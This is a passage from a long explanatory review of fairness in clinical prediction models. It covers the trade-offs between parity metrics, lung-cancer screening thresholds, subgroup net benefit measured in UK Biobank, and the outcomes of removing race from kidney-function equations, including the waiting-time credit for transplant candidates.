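When two groups have the same V and the same false negative rate but a different p, their false positive rates must differ, unless prediction is perfect (V is 100% and both error rates are zero). Chouldechova (2017) proved this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, which studied scores that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had found a similar conflict for scores that are not cut into positive and negative. Except in special cases, a score that is calibrated within each group cannot also have the same average in both groups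 both among people who have the outcome and among people who do not.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) gives equal prevalence as the only other case in which all three parities can hold. That exception rarely helps in medicine, because the groups that concern the equity standard are often those in which disease is more common. A developer can usually achieve two of the three parities, though. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal false negative rates are compatible with predictive parity if false positive rates may differ, as in the last column of the table. Whether the extra false alarms in group B are acceptable depends on what follows them. A healthy person loses little by getting a leaflet about diet, but a biopsy can cause real harm.

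### Unequal errors from accurate predictions

An accurate model can also have unequal error rates. The diabetes clinic's scores were exactly right for the wealthy district, where 200 of the 1,000 patients had a 30% risk, yet its threshold missed 40 of the 100 people who fell ill. Suppose the scores are also exactly right for a third district, where 400 patients have a 5% risk and 600 have a 30% risk. There, 200 people will develop diabetes and the threshold will miss 20 of them. The false negative rate is therefore 40% in the wealthy district and 10% in the third.

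The false positive rates differ too, at 16% and 53%. More people in the third district are above the threshold, so the clinic finds more of the future cases there but also makes more offers to people who would have stayed well.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, reach the same conclusion for a wide range of situations. They consider the best possible model, which gives each patient the exact risk that the available information supports. If that information includes group membership, the model is calibrated in every group. Its accuracy and error rates will still generally differ between groups whose risks differ, and more data will not make them equal.

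A gap in error rates can be hard to interpret. Some chest X-ray models missed more disease in women and younger patients but also raised fewer false alarms for them. An accurate score would produce the same pattern in a group at lower risk, so at least part of the gap may not come from a fault in the models.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues suggest a further check, in which an evaluator weights the patients so that age, weight and blood pressure match across groups. If the groups differ only in how common these characteristics are, and patients who share them have the same risk whatever their group, the performance gap should disappear. If it remains, the groups differ in some other way. A bad model will also pass the check if its predictions are equally wrong for the same kind of patient in every group.

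The analysis assumes that the data represent the patients and record their illnesses correctly, so it cannot reveal label bias. Unequal error rates are therefore weak evidence of unfairness, and a finding that a model is calibrated is only as reliable as the recorded diagnoses it is based on.

### Lung cancer screening with one threshold

Coots and colleagues use lung cancer screening to show what can happen when a health service tries to remove such gaps. A CT scan can find lung cancer early, but it takes time, causes worry, and sometimes leads to an unnecessary biopsy or operation. Some researchers recommend scanning people whose predicted risk is above 2%. In principle, a scan's expected benefits equal its expected drawbacks at that level of risk.

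Coots and colleagues applied an established risk model to participants in the National Lung Screening Trial, a large US study. They then calculated the thresholds that would equalise either screening rates or false negative rates across four groups.

| | Black | White | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who qualify at a 2% threshold | 74% | 62% | 36% | 35% |
| Threshold that gives every group a 62% screening rate | about 2.6% | 2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
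| False negative rate at a 2% threshold | 10% | 13% | 44% | 28% |
| Threshold that gives every group a false negative rate of about 15% | 2.3% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 1.3% |

Equal screening rates would harm some people in three of the groups. Black participants with a risk between 2% and 2.6% would lose a scan likely to do them more good than harm. Asian and Hispanic participants with a risk between 1.2% and 2% would get a scan likely to do them more harm than good. White participants would see no change.

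Equalizing false negative rates would have similar effects. At the 2% threshold, the model misses a smaller share of cancers among Black participants than in any other group. Raising their threshold to 2.3% would bring their rate closer to everyone else's by causing the model to miss more of their cancers. The false negative rate among Hispanic participants is high partly for the same reason as in the third district. Fewer of them are at high risk, so a larger share of their cancers occurs in people whose individual risk is low.

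The harm to Black participants arises only if the rates must be exactly equal. Coots and colleagues discuss a proposal by Landy and colleagues for a model that screens each minority at least as often as white people. At a 2% threshold, Black participants already exceed that minimum, so their threshold would not have to be raised. The objection to this proposal is that it would still lead to unhelpful scans for Hispanic and Asian people.

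Coots and colleagues also criticise researchers who want to relax the official US screening criteria because the criteria miss a larger share of cancers in Black people than in white people. The criteria recommend annual scans for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years and who still smoke or gave up within the past 15 years. The researchers have a stronger case here, because people with the same smoking history can have different levels of risk. If Black people who have smoked a little less than the criteria require have a risk above 2%, offering them scans would benefit them, whatever the effect on error rates.

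The case for the single threshold depends on the risk estimates being accurate in each group and on a scan having similar benefits and drawbacks for people at the same risk. If the model underestimated risk in Hispanic people, part of the 44% would be a real failure. If patients in one group were less likely to get prompt treatment after a positive scan, they would benefit less from a scan at the same 2% risk. The losses are also small for anyone near the threshold, because the benefits and drawbacks of a scan nearly cancel out.

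### Can total benefit replace equity?

Coots and colleagues use this example and others to argue for a consequentialist approach, which judges an algorithm's fairness by its effects on people rather than by its inputs or error rates. In their view, designers should list the possible outcomes for patients, decide how good or bad each one is, estimate how often it would happen under each candidate algorithm, and choose the algorithm with the greatest total benefit. The total could include years of life, quality of life, and the costs of unnecessary tests.

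This works well for lung scans because, as Coots and colleagues treat them, one person's scan does not prevent another's. A health service therefore achieves the greatest total benefit by offering a scan to everyone who can expect to gain from it, and no group has to give anything up. In the trial data, this policy also screens Black participants most often, and Black men have the highest rate of lung cancer in the United States.

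When resources are scarce, the most efficient policy may leave out the people who are worst off. Coots and colleagues recognise this in discussing kidney transplants, and accept that policymakers may want some parity in who receives kidneys, even if a healthier Black patient sometimes goes ahead of a sicker white one. Policymakers who choose parity are pursuing something other than total health. Coots and colleagues ask only that they confront the trade-off openly instead of hiding it in an inaccurate estimate of kidney function.

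A total also does not show who benefits. A consequentialist can fix this by giving extra weight to benefits for the worse-off, as the Priority View does. Coots and colleagues leave room for such weights, since they expect designers to define benefit by reconciling different people's values. They concede that reconciling these values is difficult and that some scholars reject consequentialist approaches to policy partly for that reason. Extra weight for the worse-off makes equity part of the calculation. Without it, total benefit can replace parity metrics but not the equity standard.

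### Counting the burden a group already has

Net benefit is a common measure of whether a prediction model does more good than harm. It counts the cases a model finds and subtracts the false positives, which are given less weight because they matter less. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero in every group, even though it does more harm in groups where more people are ill. This makes the measure unsuitable for comparing groups.

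Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a version that includes the illness already present. Their preprint has since appeared in the journal *Epidemiology*, as Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues (2025). The formula for subgroup net benefit is:

sNB = 1 − π + (λ/N) × (TP − FP × t/(1 − t))

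- π is the share of the group who have the disease or will develop it, so 1 − π is the share who would be free of it with no model at all.
- N is the number of people in the group.
- TP is the number of true positives, the cases the model finds.
- FP is the number of false positives.
- t is the decision threshold, and t/(1 − t) is the harm of one false positive as a fraction of the benefit of one true positive. At a threshold of 15% this is 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18.
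- λ is the effect of the treatment. If a programme prevents 58% of the cases it reaches, λ is 0.58.

A score of 1 means that the disease places no burden on the group, and a score of 0 means that everyone has it and nobody receives treatment.

The formula gives each person's result a value, adds up the values and divides by N. An untreated person counts as 1 if healthy and 0 if ill. Treatment raises an ill person's value to λ and lowers a healthy person's value by h. At the threshold t, the expected benefit of treatment equals the expected harm, so t × λ = (1 − t) × h, and therefore h = λ × t/(1 − t).

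In an invented example, groups A and B again have 1,000 people each, with prevalences of 5% and 10%, and λ is 0.58. The model makes 100 false positives in each group, which offset 17.6 true positives at the 15% threshold. In group A, the model finds 60% of cases, or 30 people. This raises the group's score by 0.58 × (30 − 17.6), or 7.2, from 950 to 957.2 per 1,000.

| Share of group B's cases found | Group A, per 1,000 | Group B, per 1,000 | Gap |
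|---|---|---|---|
| No model in either group | 950 | 900 | 50 |
| 60% | 957.2 | 924.6 | 32.6 |
| 40% | 957.2 | 913.0 | 44.2 |
| 20% | 957.2 | 901.4 | 55.8 |

If the model finds 40% of cases in group B, its false negative rate is 60% there and 40% in group A. It would fail a test of equal error rates, yet the gap falls from 50 to 44.2. Group B has twice as many cases, so the model finds more people there, 40 against 30, despite finding a smaller share. At 30%, the model would find 30 people in each group and the gap would not change. Below 30%, both groups may still gain, but group A gains more and the gap widens.

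The original diabetes clinic is exactly at such a break-even point. Its score finds 60 future cases and produces 140 false positives in each district, so if the programme worked equally well in both, the gap would stay at 50 per 1,000, leaving the poor district no further behind than it would be with no programme.

A model that narrows the gap may still not be good enough. In the invented case, a model that finds 60% of group B's cases would improve the group's score by a further 11.6 per 1,000. If engineers could plausibly build that model, Braveman's definition would still count the remaining shortfall as a disparity. Subgroup net benefit is most useful when evaluators compare a model with the best realistic alternative as well as with no model.

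### Results from UK Biobank

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the measure on UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers. Their first model predicted who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could refer people to a diet and exercise programme. It used a threshold of 15% and a λ of 0.58, taken from a trial of such a programme. Of the 477,558 people in the data, 94.3% were white, 2.1% were Asian and 1.6% were Black.

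With no programme, the score per 10,000 people was 9,801 for white people, 9,572 for Black people and 9,380 for Asian people. With a model that included ethnicity, the scores rose to 9,808, 9,597 and 9,435. The gap between white and Asian people fell from 421 to 373 per 10,000, a reduction of 48 (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). Every group gained, and Asian people, who had the most diabetes, gained most, but almost nine-tenths of the gap remained. A version without ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian people and helped them less, by 32 per 10,000.

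The researchers also simulated referring a random 5% of people, regardless of risk or ethnicity. This gives each group the same chance of a place, which satisfies the simplest kind of parity. The gap between white and Asian people narrowed, but only because false positives harmed both groups, and white people more. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues report that the gap fell by 25 per 10,000. Their formula gives about 14 with a λ of 0.58, and 25 only if the programme prevents every case it reaches. Either way, this is levelling down, because both groups end up worse off than with no programme. A narrowing gap in subgroup net benefit can therefore mislead, just as a narrowing gap in error rates can.

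Their second model predicted lung cancer within six years, and they compared fifths of the population grouped by deprivation. At a threshold of 1.5%, the model selected just under 5% of people for a scan. The score of the most deprived fifth rose by 5 per 10,000, the largest gain of any fifth, and the gap between the highest and lowest fifths fell from 42 to 38.

The results changed when the researchers allowed scans for only 3% or 1% of people, because a scan for one person then meant no scan for another. They tried different thresholds for the most deprived fifth and for everyone else, and looked for combinations where any further gain for the whole population would make the most deprived fifth worse off, or the reverse. With scans for 3% of people, switching from the combination that was best for the whole population to the one that was best for the most deprived fifth raised that fifth's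 score by 4.2 per 10,000 and lowered the whole population's by 0.8. If the fifths are equal in size, the score for everyone outside the most deprived fifth would fall by about 2 per 10,000.

Many people would accept that exchange, but some would not. The formula describes the options but doesn't determine which one is better. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues note that a health service could also avoid the choice by paying for more scans.

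These results are calculations. Nobody in UK Biobank attended a programme or had a scan because of the models, and the treatment effects came from other studies. The main analysis also used the same treatment effect for every group. If Asian patients attended the programme less often, perhaps because it did not suit their diet or working hours, λ would be lower for them and the gap would narrow less. The formula allows a different λ for each group, but researchers need separate evidence to set it. The formula does not correct for missing diagnoses. If doctors overlook diabetes in one group, π will be too low and the group will appear healthier than it is.

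### When the same illness costs one group more

Subgroup net benefit measures every group in the same unit, the difference between being healthy and being ill without treatment. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* that this unit may not be worth the same to everyone. If it isn't, adding scores from different groups is like adding amounts in different currencies.

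The main example concerns conventional net benefit, which has the same problem with a slightly different unit. It compares giving cholesterol-lowering treatment to people whose risk is above 3% on SCORE2, a European heart risk calculator, with giving it to everyone. Using SCORE2 was worse than treating everyone by the equivalent of 16 true positives per 10,000 among men, but better by 34.5 among women. With equal numbers of men and women, SCORE2 is better on average by about 9.

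A true positive is worth more in men, however, because the treatment appears to prevent 28% of major events in men and 15% in women. After multiplying by these effects, men lose about 4.5 prevented events and women gain about 5.2, so SCORE2 is still slightly better. If the treatment prevented only 12% of events in women, they would gain 4.1 and treating everyone would be better. The threshold was chosen to illustrate the problem, and recalibrating SCORE2 for men might remove it. But the example shows that a conclusion about total benefit can depend on how much a treatment helps each group.

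For health equity, the more important difference may be in how much harm the illness does. If diabetes does more damage to people who are already disadvantaged, as Braveman's reasoning suggests, each missed case does more harm in the poor district, and a measure that counts every missed case equally will understate the gap between the districts. Researchers could give missed cases in the poor district more weight, but they would have to justify how much.

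### Training models to satisfy parity

Developers have also tried to build parity into a model during training. The method adds a penalty to the usual measure of prediction error when the model's predictions differ too much between groups. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020), an early large test, applied several such penalties to neural networks that predicted death in hospital, long stays and readmission. It used three US databases, the largest with more than 8 million patients, and examined 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic.

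Penalizing models for unequal error rates usually made predictions more alike across groups, as intended. With few exceptions, it also made predictions less accurate for every group, and accuracy fell further as the penalty increased. Calibration within groups generally worsened too. In one case, a penalty meant to make predictions more similar for women and men who were later readmitted made them less similar.

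Penalizing a model for unequal average predictions, whatever the patients' outcomes, sometimes did little damage, however. For Black patients at Stanford, it raised the AUC of the readmission model from 0.66 to 0.69. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah also acknowledged that a different way of imposing parity might have reduced accuracy less. They concluded that constraining a model in this way is not enough to promote health equity and "may actively work against" it. The evidence that it may work against equity is indirect, since they measured the quality of predictions and not what happened to patients. But doctors will usually make worse decisions with a less accurate and less well calibrated model.

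McCradden, Joshi and colleagues warn in *When Your Only Tool Is A Hammer* that a model adjusted to ignore differences between groups may look neutral but no longer describes patients' real risks. Some of these differences are biological, some come from prejudice or poor access to care, and many are a mixture that nobody can separate. Hospitals using such a model may mistake fair-looking predictions for fair outcomes, and discover their mistake only after years of treating patients.

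The metrics that developers report can lead people to mistake equal error rates for health equity. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) describes a heart-risk model trained to have similar error rates across groups. Among people who developed heart disease, the gap between women's and men's predicted risks fell from 0.0167 to 0.0059. The model became fairer by that metric, but the figure does not show whether the women's predictions improved, the men's got worse, or anyone avoided a heart attack.

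Error rates are still useful as a warning. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* recommends reporting gaps in false negative rates together with calibration, net benefit at the threshold, and the clinical consequences of errors for each group.

### Fair algorithms with unfair results, and the reverse

Even a full set of statistics describes only the model, whose effect on equity also depends on how a hospital uses it. In *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, Kim, Hasan and colleagues (2024) separate a model's performance from its effect on equity, and their framework for hospitals describes four scenarios.

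| | Its use advances health equity | Its use fails to advance health equity |
|---|---|---|
| Passes fairness tests on past data | The model works well for a disadvantaged group, and their health improves | The model works well for everyone, but the hospital's use of it harms a disadvantaged group |
| Fails fairness tests on past data | The model appears to work badly for a disadvantaged group, but its use corrects an older inequity | The model works badly for a disadvantaged group, and their health falls further behind |

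The double-booking in the invented clinic has a real counterpart. Kim and colleagues cite a published case study of a model that identified patients at high risk of missing appointments, which concluded that double-booking these patients would worsen health inequities. A patient with a 40% risk of missing an appointment still attends 60% of the time. Equalising the model's error rates would not have helped, because the harm came from the booking rule. The clinic could have used the same predictions to offer reminders or transport.

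A lack of staff can have a similar effect. Suppose a model is equally accurate at two hospitals. One has enough nurses to contact every patient the model flags, and the other, which serves a poorer area, can contact only half. The first hospital's patients will benefit more, but an audit of the predictions will not detect this difference.

Unequal error rates can also mislead when doctors have underdiagnosed a disease in a disadvantaged group. Kim and colleagues mention peripheral artery disease, chronic kidney disease and mental illness. If a model correctly flags a patient whose kidney disease no doctor has noticed, the flag counts as a false positive because the hospital's records show no diagnosis. The model will then appear to perform worst in the group that doctors have neglected most. A developer who responded by raising the threshold for that group would leave more of its patients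 undiagnosed.

Hospital staff may be quicker to record a "behavioural emergency" for Black patients, and this overdiagnosis can lead to sedation or physical restraint. A model that accurately predicts recorded emergencies has partly learned how staff react. Using it to decide whom to watch or restrain could make the disparity worse. Sending early help to everyone it identifies as high risk might instead prevent some emergencies in every group.

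These examples of poorly scoring models that promote equity came from discussions among hospital staff and other experts, and Kim and colleagues do not report a trial of any of them. The examples also do not justify ignoring bad results, since a model can score poorly for a disadvantaged group simply because it works poorly for that group. To find out which explanation is right, a hospital would have to examine the patients whom the model flagged but whose records listed them as healthy.

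## What changed when race was removed from clinical equations

Hospitals rarely test whether changing an algorithm narrows a health gap between groups. The closest thing to such a test is the removal of patients' recorded race from clinical equations. A growing number of medical specialties have moved away from race-based tools, according to *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the US health policy research group KFF. In kidney transplantation, the change took effect nationwide on known dates, so researchers can compare what happened before and after.

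### Why race entered the equations

Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. A rate below 60 is one sign of chronic kidney disease. Measuring GFR directly involves injecting a tracer and collecting timed samples of blood and urine, so laboratories usually calculate an estimated GFR (eGFR) from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

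The researchers who developed the US equations found that Black participants had more creatinine in their blood, on average, than other participants with the same measured GFR. To avoid underestimating Black patients' kidney function, they added a multiplier. It raised a Black patient's eGFR by 21.2% in the MDRD equation and by 15.9% in its 2009 successor, CKD-EPI, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*. Equations that use recorded race are called race-aware, and those that ignore it are called race-unaware.

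Critics object that the multiplier treats a social category as biology. *Addressing Bias in Clinical Algorithms to Advance Health Equity*, published by the AFT, a US union of teachers and health workers, notes that researchers attributed the extra creatinine to greater muscle mass without supporting evidence. Even a correct average may not fit a particular Black patient, especially one who has lost muscle during a long illness. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* also reports concerns about inconsistent racial categories and about patients who identify as multiracial. Two hospitals could report values that differ by 16% for the same blood sample because they recorded the patient's race differently.

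Defenders of the race multiplier respond that removing it makes the estimate less accurate for the people the change is meant to help. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the race-aware equation led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and other patients with the same measured GFR. Coots and colleagues similarly argue that the adjustment was meant to keep the estimates calibrated in both groups.

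Both complaints can be right, because a social category such as race can carry statistical information about diet, illness or muscle and still be a crude guide to any one person. The practical question is how large an equation's errors are with and without race, and how those errors affect patients.

### How far off the estimates were

In 2021 a task force from two US kidney organisations recommended that every laboratory in the country switch to a new equation that does not use race. *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation* (Delgado, Baweja and colleagues, 2022) describes how the task force compared 26 ways of estimating GFR, weighing the consequences for patients as well as accuracy. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) presented the new equation in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* and tested it against measured GFR in 4,050 people, 579 of them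 Black. The table gives the median error of three versions, in mL/min/1.73 m².

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009 equation without the multiplier | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

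Some hospitals had already dropped the multiplier on their own without refitting the equation, and this produced the large error in the second row. Refitting halved that error for Black patients, but it made the estimates for everyone else less accurate and left the gap between the groups as wide as it was before the refit. Of the three equations, the old race-aware one came closest to equal errors across the groups.

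The direction of the errors also matters. The old equation overestimated kidney function in Black patients, while the 2021 equation underestimates it. Underestimating does them less harm where a low eGFR leads to earlier treatment. But the 2021 equation overestimates kidney function in other patients, which may delay their treatment.

Adding a second blood test, for cystatin C, removes much of the conflict. The kidneys also filter this protein, and its level differs less by race than creatinine's does. When Inker and colleagues combined the two markers, the race-unaware equation was more accurate than with creatinine alone, and the gap between groups shrank. More than 90% of estimates were within 30% of the measured value in both groups. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, a meta-analysis, found that equations using both markers had the same average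 error for Black and other participants, though the figure for Black participants was much less certain. The task force recommended wider use of cystatin C, especially to confirm results in people with kidney disease or at risk of it. It put the creatinine equation first partly because every laboratory could adopt it immediately.

Only 14 of the 579 Black participants in the comparison by Inker and colleagues had a measured GFR below 30, so we can learn little from the table about people who are close to needing a transplant. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) studied such people, using data from 1,658 Black adults with chronic kidney disease. Among those with a measured GFR between 20 and 25, the 2009 equation's estimate was 5.1 too high with the multiplier and 1.3 too high without it. Between 30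 and 40, it was 3.7 too high with the multiplier and less than 2 too low without it. The multiplier helped only between 40 and 45, where the estimate was almost exactly right with it and 5.9 too low without it.

In this study, the multiplier made estimates less accurate for Black patients with a GFR between 15 and 40, especially near the point where patients qualify for a transplant. Williams's claim of equal treatment at equal GFR may hold on average, but it does not hold for patients near that threshold, who have the most at stake. The 2021 equation gives Black patients values between those calculated with and without the multiplier, so it probably corrects part of the error near the transplant threshold and introduces a smaller error at higher GFRs.

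### Two years at the transplant threshold

In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start accruing waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR falls to 20. Suppose a Black patient's eGFR is 18 without the race multiplier. Under the 2009 equation, the laboratory would have reported 20.9, and the patient would not have qualified until the unadjusted figure fell to about 17.3.

Zelnick and colleagues calculated how long this could delay patients by applying the 2009 equation, with and without the multiplier, to the same patients' yearly blood tests. With the multiplier, 462 of 1,616 patients fell below 20 during the study. Without it, another 127 would have done so, and the median time to reach the threshold would have been 12.0 years instead of 13.9. These are recalculations, and a patient who crosses the threshold still needs a referral, an evaluation and a donor. But a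 delay of almost two years is serious when the average wait is three to five years and, as Coots and colleagues report, more than half of listed candidates were expected to die or leave the list before getting a kidney.

In July 2022, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for US transplants, required hospitals to use a race-unaware eGFR for transplant candidates. From 5 January 2023, it also gave Black candidates credit for waiting time they had lost because of the old, race-aware equation. According to SRTR, the national transplant registry, for a candidate to get this credit, a hospital has to show that their eGFR was above 20 with the old equation and would have been 20 or lower without race. The candidate's waiting time then starts from the date of that test.

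### What happened to transplants

The strongest evidence on outcomes comes from a March 2026 study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, which analysed all US kidney transplants between January 2022 and June 2025. *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that more than 21,000 Black candidates received credit for waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings right after the policy began and then levelled off. During the study, 7,484 of the candidates with credit received a kidney, though many would have received one anyway.

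Khazanchi and colleagues compared the rate after the policy with the trend before it, a design called an interrupted time series. This accounts for an increase that was already under way, but not for other changes that happened at the same time as the policy. OPTN had similarly warned in its six-month monitoring report that the policy may not have caused the fall in waiting-list deaths among Black candidates, because deaths had also fallen in every other group. The Khazanchi transplant study is more convincing because the rate for other candidates did not change significantly when the policy began.

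Based on the same result, L. Ebony Boulware, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, suggested that the policy had not harmed people of other races. That is plausible but hard to prove. A kidney that goes to one candidate cannot go to another, and about 69% of the candidates in the study were not Black. If the supply of kidneys had been fixed, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would have meant a loss of only about 2.4 per 1,000 for the others, which a study could easily miss. The overall transplant rate was rising at the time, so other candidates may have gained slightly less than they would have without the policy.

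Many Black candidates did not get any waiting time back. Jesse Schold's national analysis, described by the University of Colorado's Anschutz medical campus, found that hospitals had modified the waiting time for 32% of Black candidates' listings in the first year. Some of the remaining candidates had never lost time, and others could not prove that they had. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reported that 274 Black patients at one hospital were eligible for credit, but only 109 received it. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records, and nine had died. Patients who could not afford a doctor and learned of their disease only when their kidneys failed have no old test to correct, so the remedy tends to miss some of the most disadvantaged people in the group it is for.

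In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella, chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund, explains the levelling off by saying that the credit made up for waiting time already lost, and once hospitals had applied it, the remaining obstacle was getting onto the list. White candidates still had the highest transplant rate at the end of the study. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, a statement from one of the institutions behind the research, also calls for help with early specialist care and transplant evaluation.

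These results concern the waiting-time credit, not the new equation, which hospitals had been using for transplant candidates for about six months when the credit began. They are good evidence that an institution can reduce a disparity by compensating people for a known measurement error, but much weaker evidence about the effect of a race-unaware equation by itself.

### Diagnoses and drug doses

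To estimate the effect on diagnoses, researchers have mostly applied the old and new equations to the same stored blood tests and counted how many people each equation would classify as ill. They have not tracked whether doctors actually made or withdrew diagnoses.

*Performance of the 2021 Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate CKD-EPI Refit* cites a US projection that the race-free 2021 equation would increase diagnoses of chronic kidney disease by 11% among Black adults and reduce them by 20% among everyone else. Williams puts that reduction at 5.51 million people. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* found changes in the same directions in the US military health system, and estimated that the switch could affect the care of about 45% of its patients with the disease. In a 2025 cohort study, *When equations disagree*, up to 29% of patients no longer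 met the criteria for kidney disease under the new equation.

The switch to a race-free kidney equation may matter less elsewhere. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* studied 21,617 people in Amsterdam and found that the new equation modestly increased the number of people of African ancestry classified as having kidney disease but barely changed anyone's estimated cardiovascular risk.

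The 2021 equation overestimates GFR in people who are not Black, so some of those who lose a diagnosis will have kidney disease, though people with healthy kidneys benefit from losing it. Missed diagnoses are a problem for the equity standard as well as for accuracy, because the non-Black category includes disadvantaged groups, such as Native American, Hispanic and poor white patients. Inker and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few participants who were neither Black nor white to test the equations properly in those groups.

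The eGFR also guides prescribing, since some medicines are unsafe when the kidneys work poorly. A Black patient whose eGFR is too low could miss a useful drug, while an estimate that is too high could lead another patient to receive a dangerous one. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations*, a 2025 study, examined diabetes drugs using records from 300 Black patients and 10,000 simulated ones. The new equation had little effect on doses or eligibility. This is reassuring for diabetes drugs, but the study did not measure whether patients' health changed, and other drugs may have narrower safety margins.

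### Heart risk and the PREVENT equations

Removing race is projected to have the opposite effect in heart disease, where it may lead to less treatment for Black patients. US doctors have used a race-aware calculator, the pooled cohort equations, to decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. The American Heart Association has since released a replacement, PREVENT, which leaves out race, also predicts heart failure, and includes a measure of social deprivation based on the patient's postal code.

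Coots and colleagues cite a projection by Diao and colleagues that switching to PREVENT would reduce eligibility for statins and blood pressure drugs for about 17 million US adults. The change would affect a larger proportion of Black adults than white adults. Since Black Americans already have more heart failure, a critic could say that a change meant to promote equity would create a new disparity.

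Projected changes in eligibility are not enough to tell whether Black patients would have more heart attacks under PREVENT. The old calculator overestimated risk in every racial group, partly because fewer people smoke now and care has improved, so many of those who lose eligibility may not need the drugs. Most of them are probably close to the treatment threshold, where the expected benefit is small. PREVENT's developers also report that it is adequately calibrated for Black patients. PREVENT differs from the old calculator in several ways, so the projection does not show how much of the change comes from removing race. To learn the effect on heart attacks, researchers would have to follow patients after their doctors switch calculators, or at least estimate the benefit that each group would lose.

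A race variable can be accurate at one hospital and misleading at another. Another heart score, Get With the Guidelines–Heart Failure, adds risk points for patients who are not Black and can influence who receives intensive or specialist care. The AFT article condemns this adjustment as lacking any scientific justification. Coots and colleagues reply that Black patients in the original data were less likely to die in hospital. They suggest that the Black patients who got into the cardiology service may have had unusually good access to care, because patients who had already seen a cardiologist were more likely to get in and fewer Black patients had seen one. If so, the score would underestimate risk for Black patients at a hospital that mainly serves people without such access.

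### A better model that changes few decisions

Coots and colleagues directly tested how much an accurate race-aware model is worth. They used national health survey data on about 18,000 adults to build two models of a person's risk of having diabetes. Both used age and body mass index, and one also used race and ethnicity. Current guidelines recommend a blood test for anyone whose risk is above 1.5%.

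The race-unaware model was badly calibrated. It underestimated risk in Asian people, so some who needed a blood test would not have been offered one, and it overestimated risk in white people. Adding race corrected much of this miscalibration. Yet both models gave the same recommendation to 94% of people. The race-aware model increased the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%, and the gains were small in every racial group.

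The benefit is so small because using race mostly changes recommendations for people near the threshold, where, as with lung scans, the benefits and drawbacks nearly cancel out. Coots and colleagues argue that developers should weigh this small benefit against possible harms that nobody has measured, such as stigma or encouraging the belief that races are biologically distinct. They do not conclude that models should leave out race.

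The result depends on a simple calculation in which every blood test costs the same and every case found brings the same benefit, so it leaves out any extra harm that undiagnosed diabetes does to disadvantaged people. The average effect can also be small even when a few people lose a lot. Among the 6% whose recommendation changes, some have diabetes that a blood test would have found.

The argument also does not apply to kidney transplants. An eGFR of 20 is an administrative cut-off for a scarce resource. A patient at 19 starts to accumulate waiting time and a patient at 21 does not, even though the second may need a kidney almost as badly. Small errors near the cut-off can therefore lose a patient years of waiting time.

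### When a change helps in one use and harms in another

Removing race from the equations used to interpret lung function tests could help Black patients in some cases and harm them in others. Doctors compare a patient's result with the value expected for someone of the same age, sex and height, and many laboratories have also adjusted that value for race. The AFT article argues that this adjustment makes disease in Black patients look milder and delays diagnosis. But doctors also use these tests to decide whether a patient with lung cancer has enough lung function to survive surgery. Without the adjustment, a Black patient's lungs would look weaker. That could lead to earlier treatment for lung disease, but a surgeon might refuse an operation that the patient could have survived.

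A calculator that predicts whether a woman can give birth vaginally after a caesarean used to give lower chances of success to Black and Hispanic women, and critics feared that doctors would steer them towards another caesarean. Its developers have since produced a version that does not use race and has similar overall accuracy, but Coots and colleagues point out that the developers did not report its accuracy for each racial group. The new version may spare some women an unnecessary caesarean, but if it overestimates other women's chances, more of them will attempt a vaginal birth and have avoidable complications.

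Braveman's definition of health equity compares the health of the disadvantaged group with that of the advantaged one. An equation therefore cannot be judged only by whether it includes race or whether removing race changes the number of diagnoses. The definition also does not specify how to weigh an earlier diagnosis against a refused operation, so judging such cases requires estimating how many patients each change affects and how much it matters to them.

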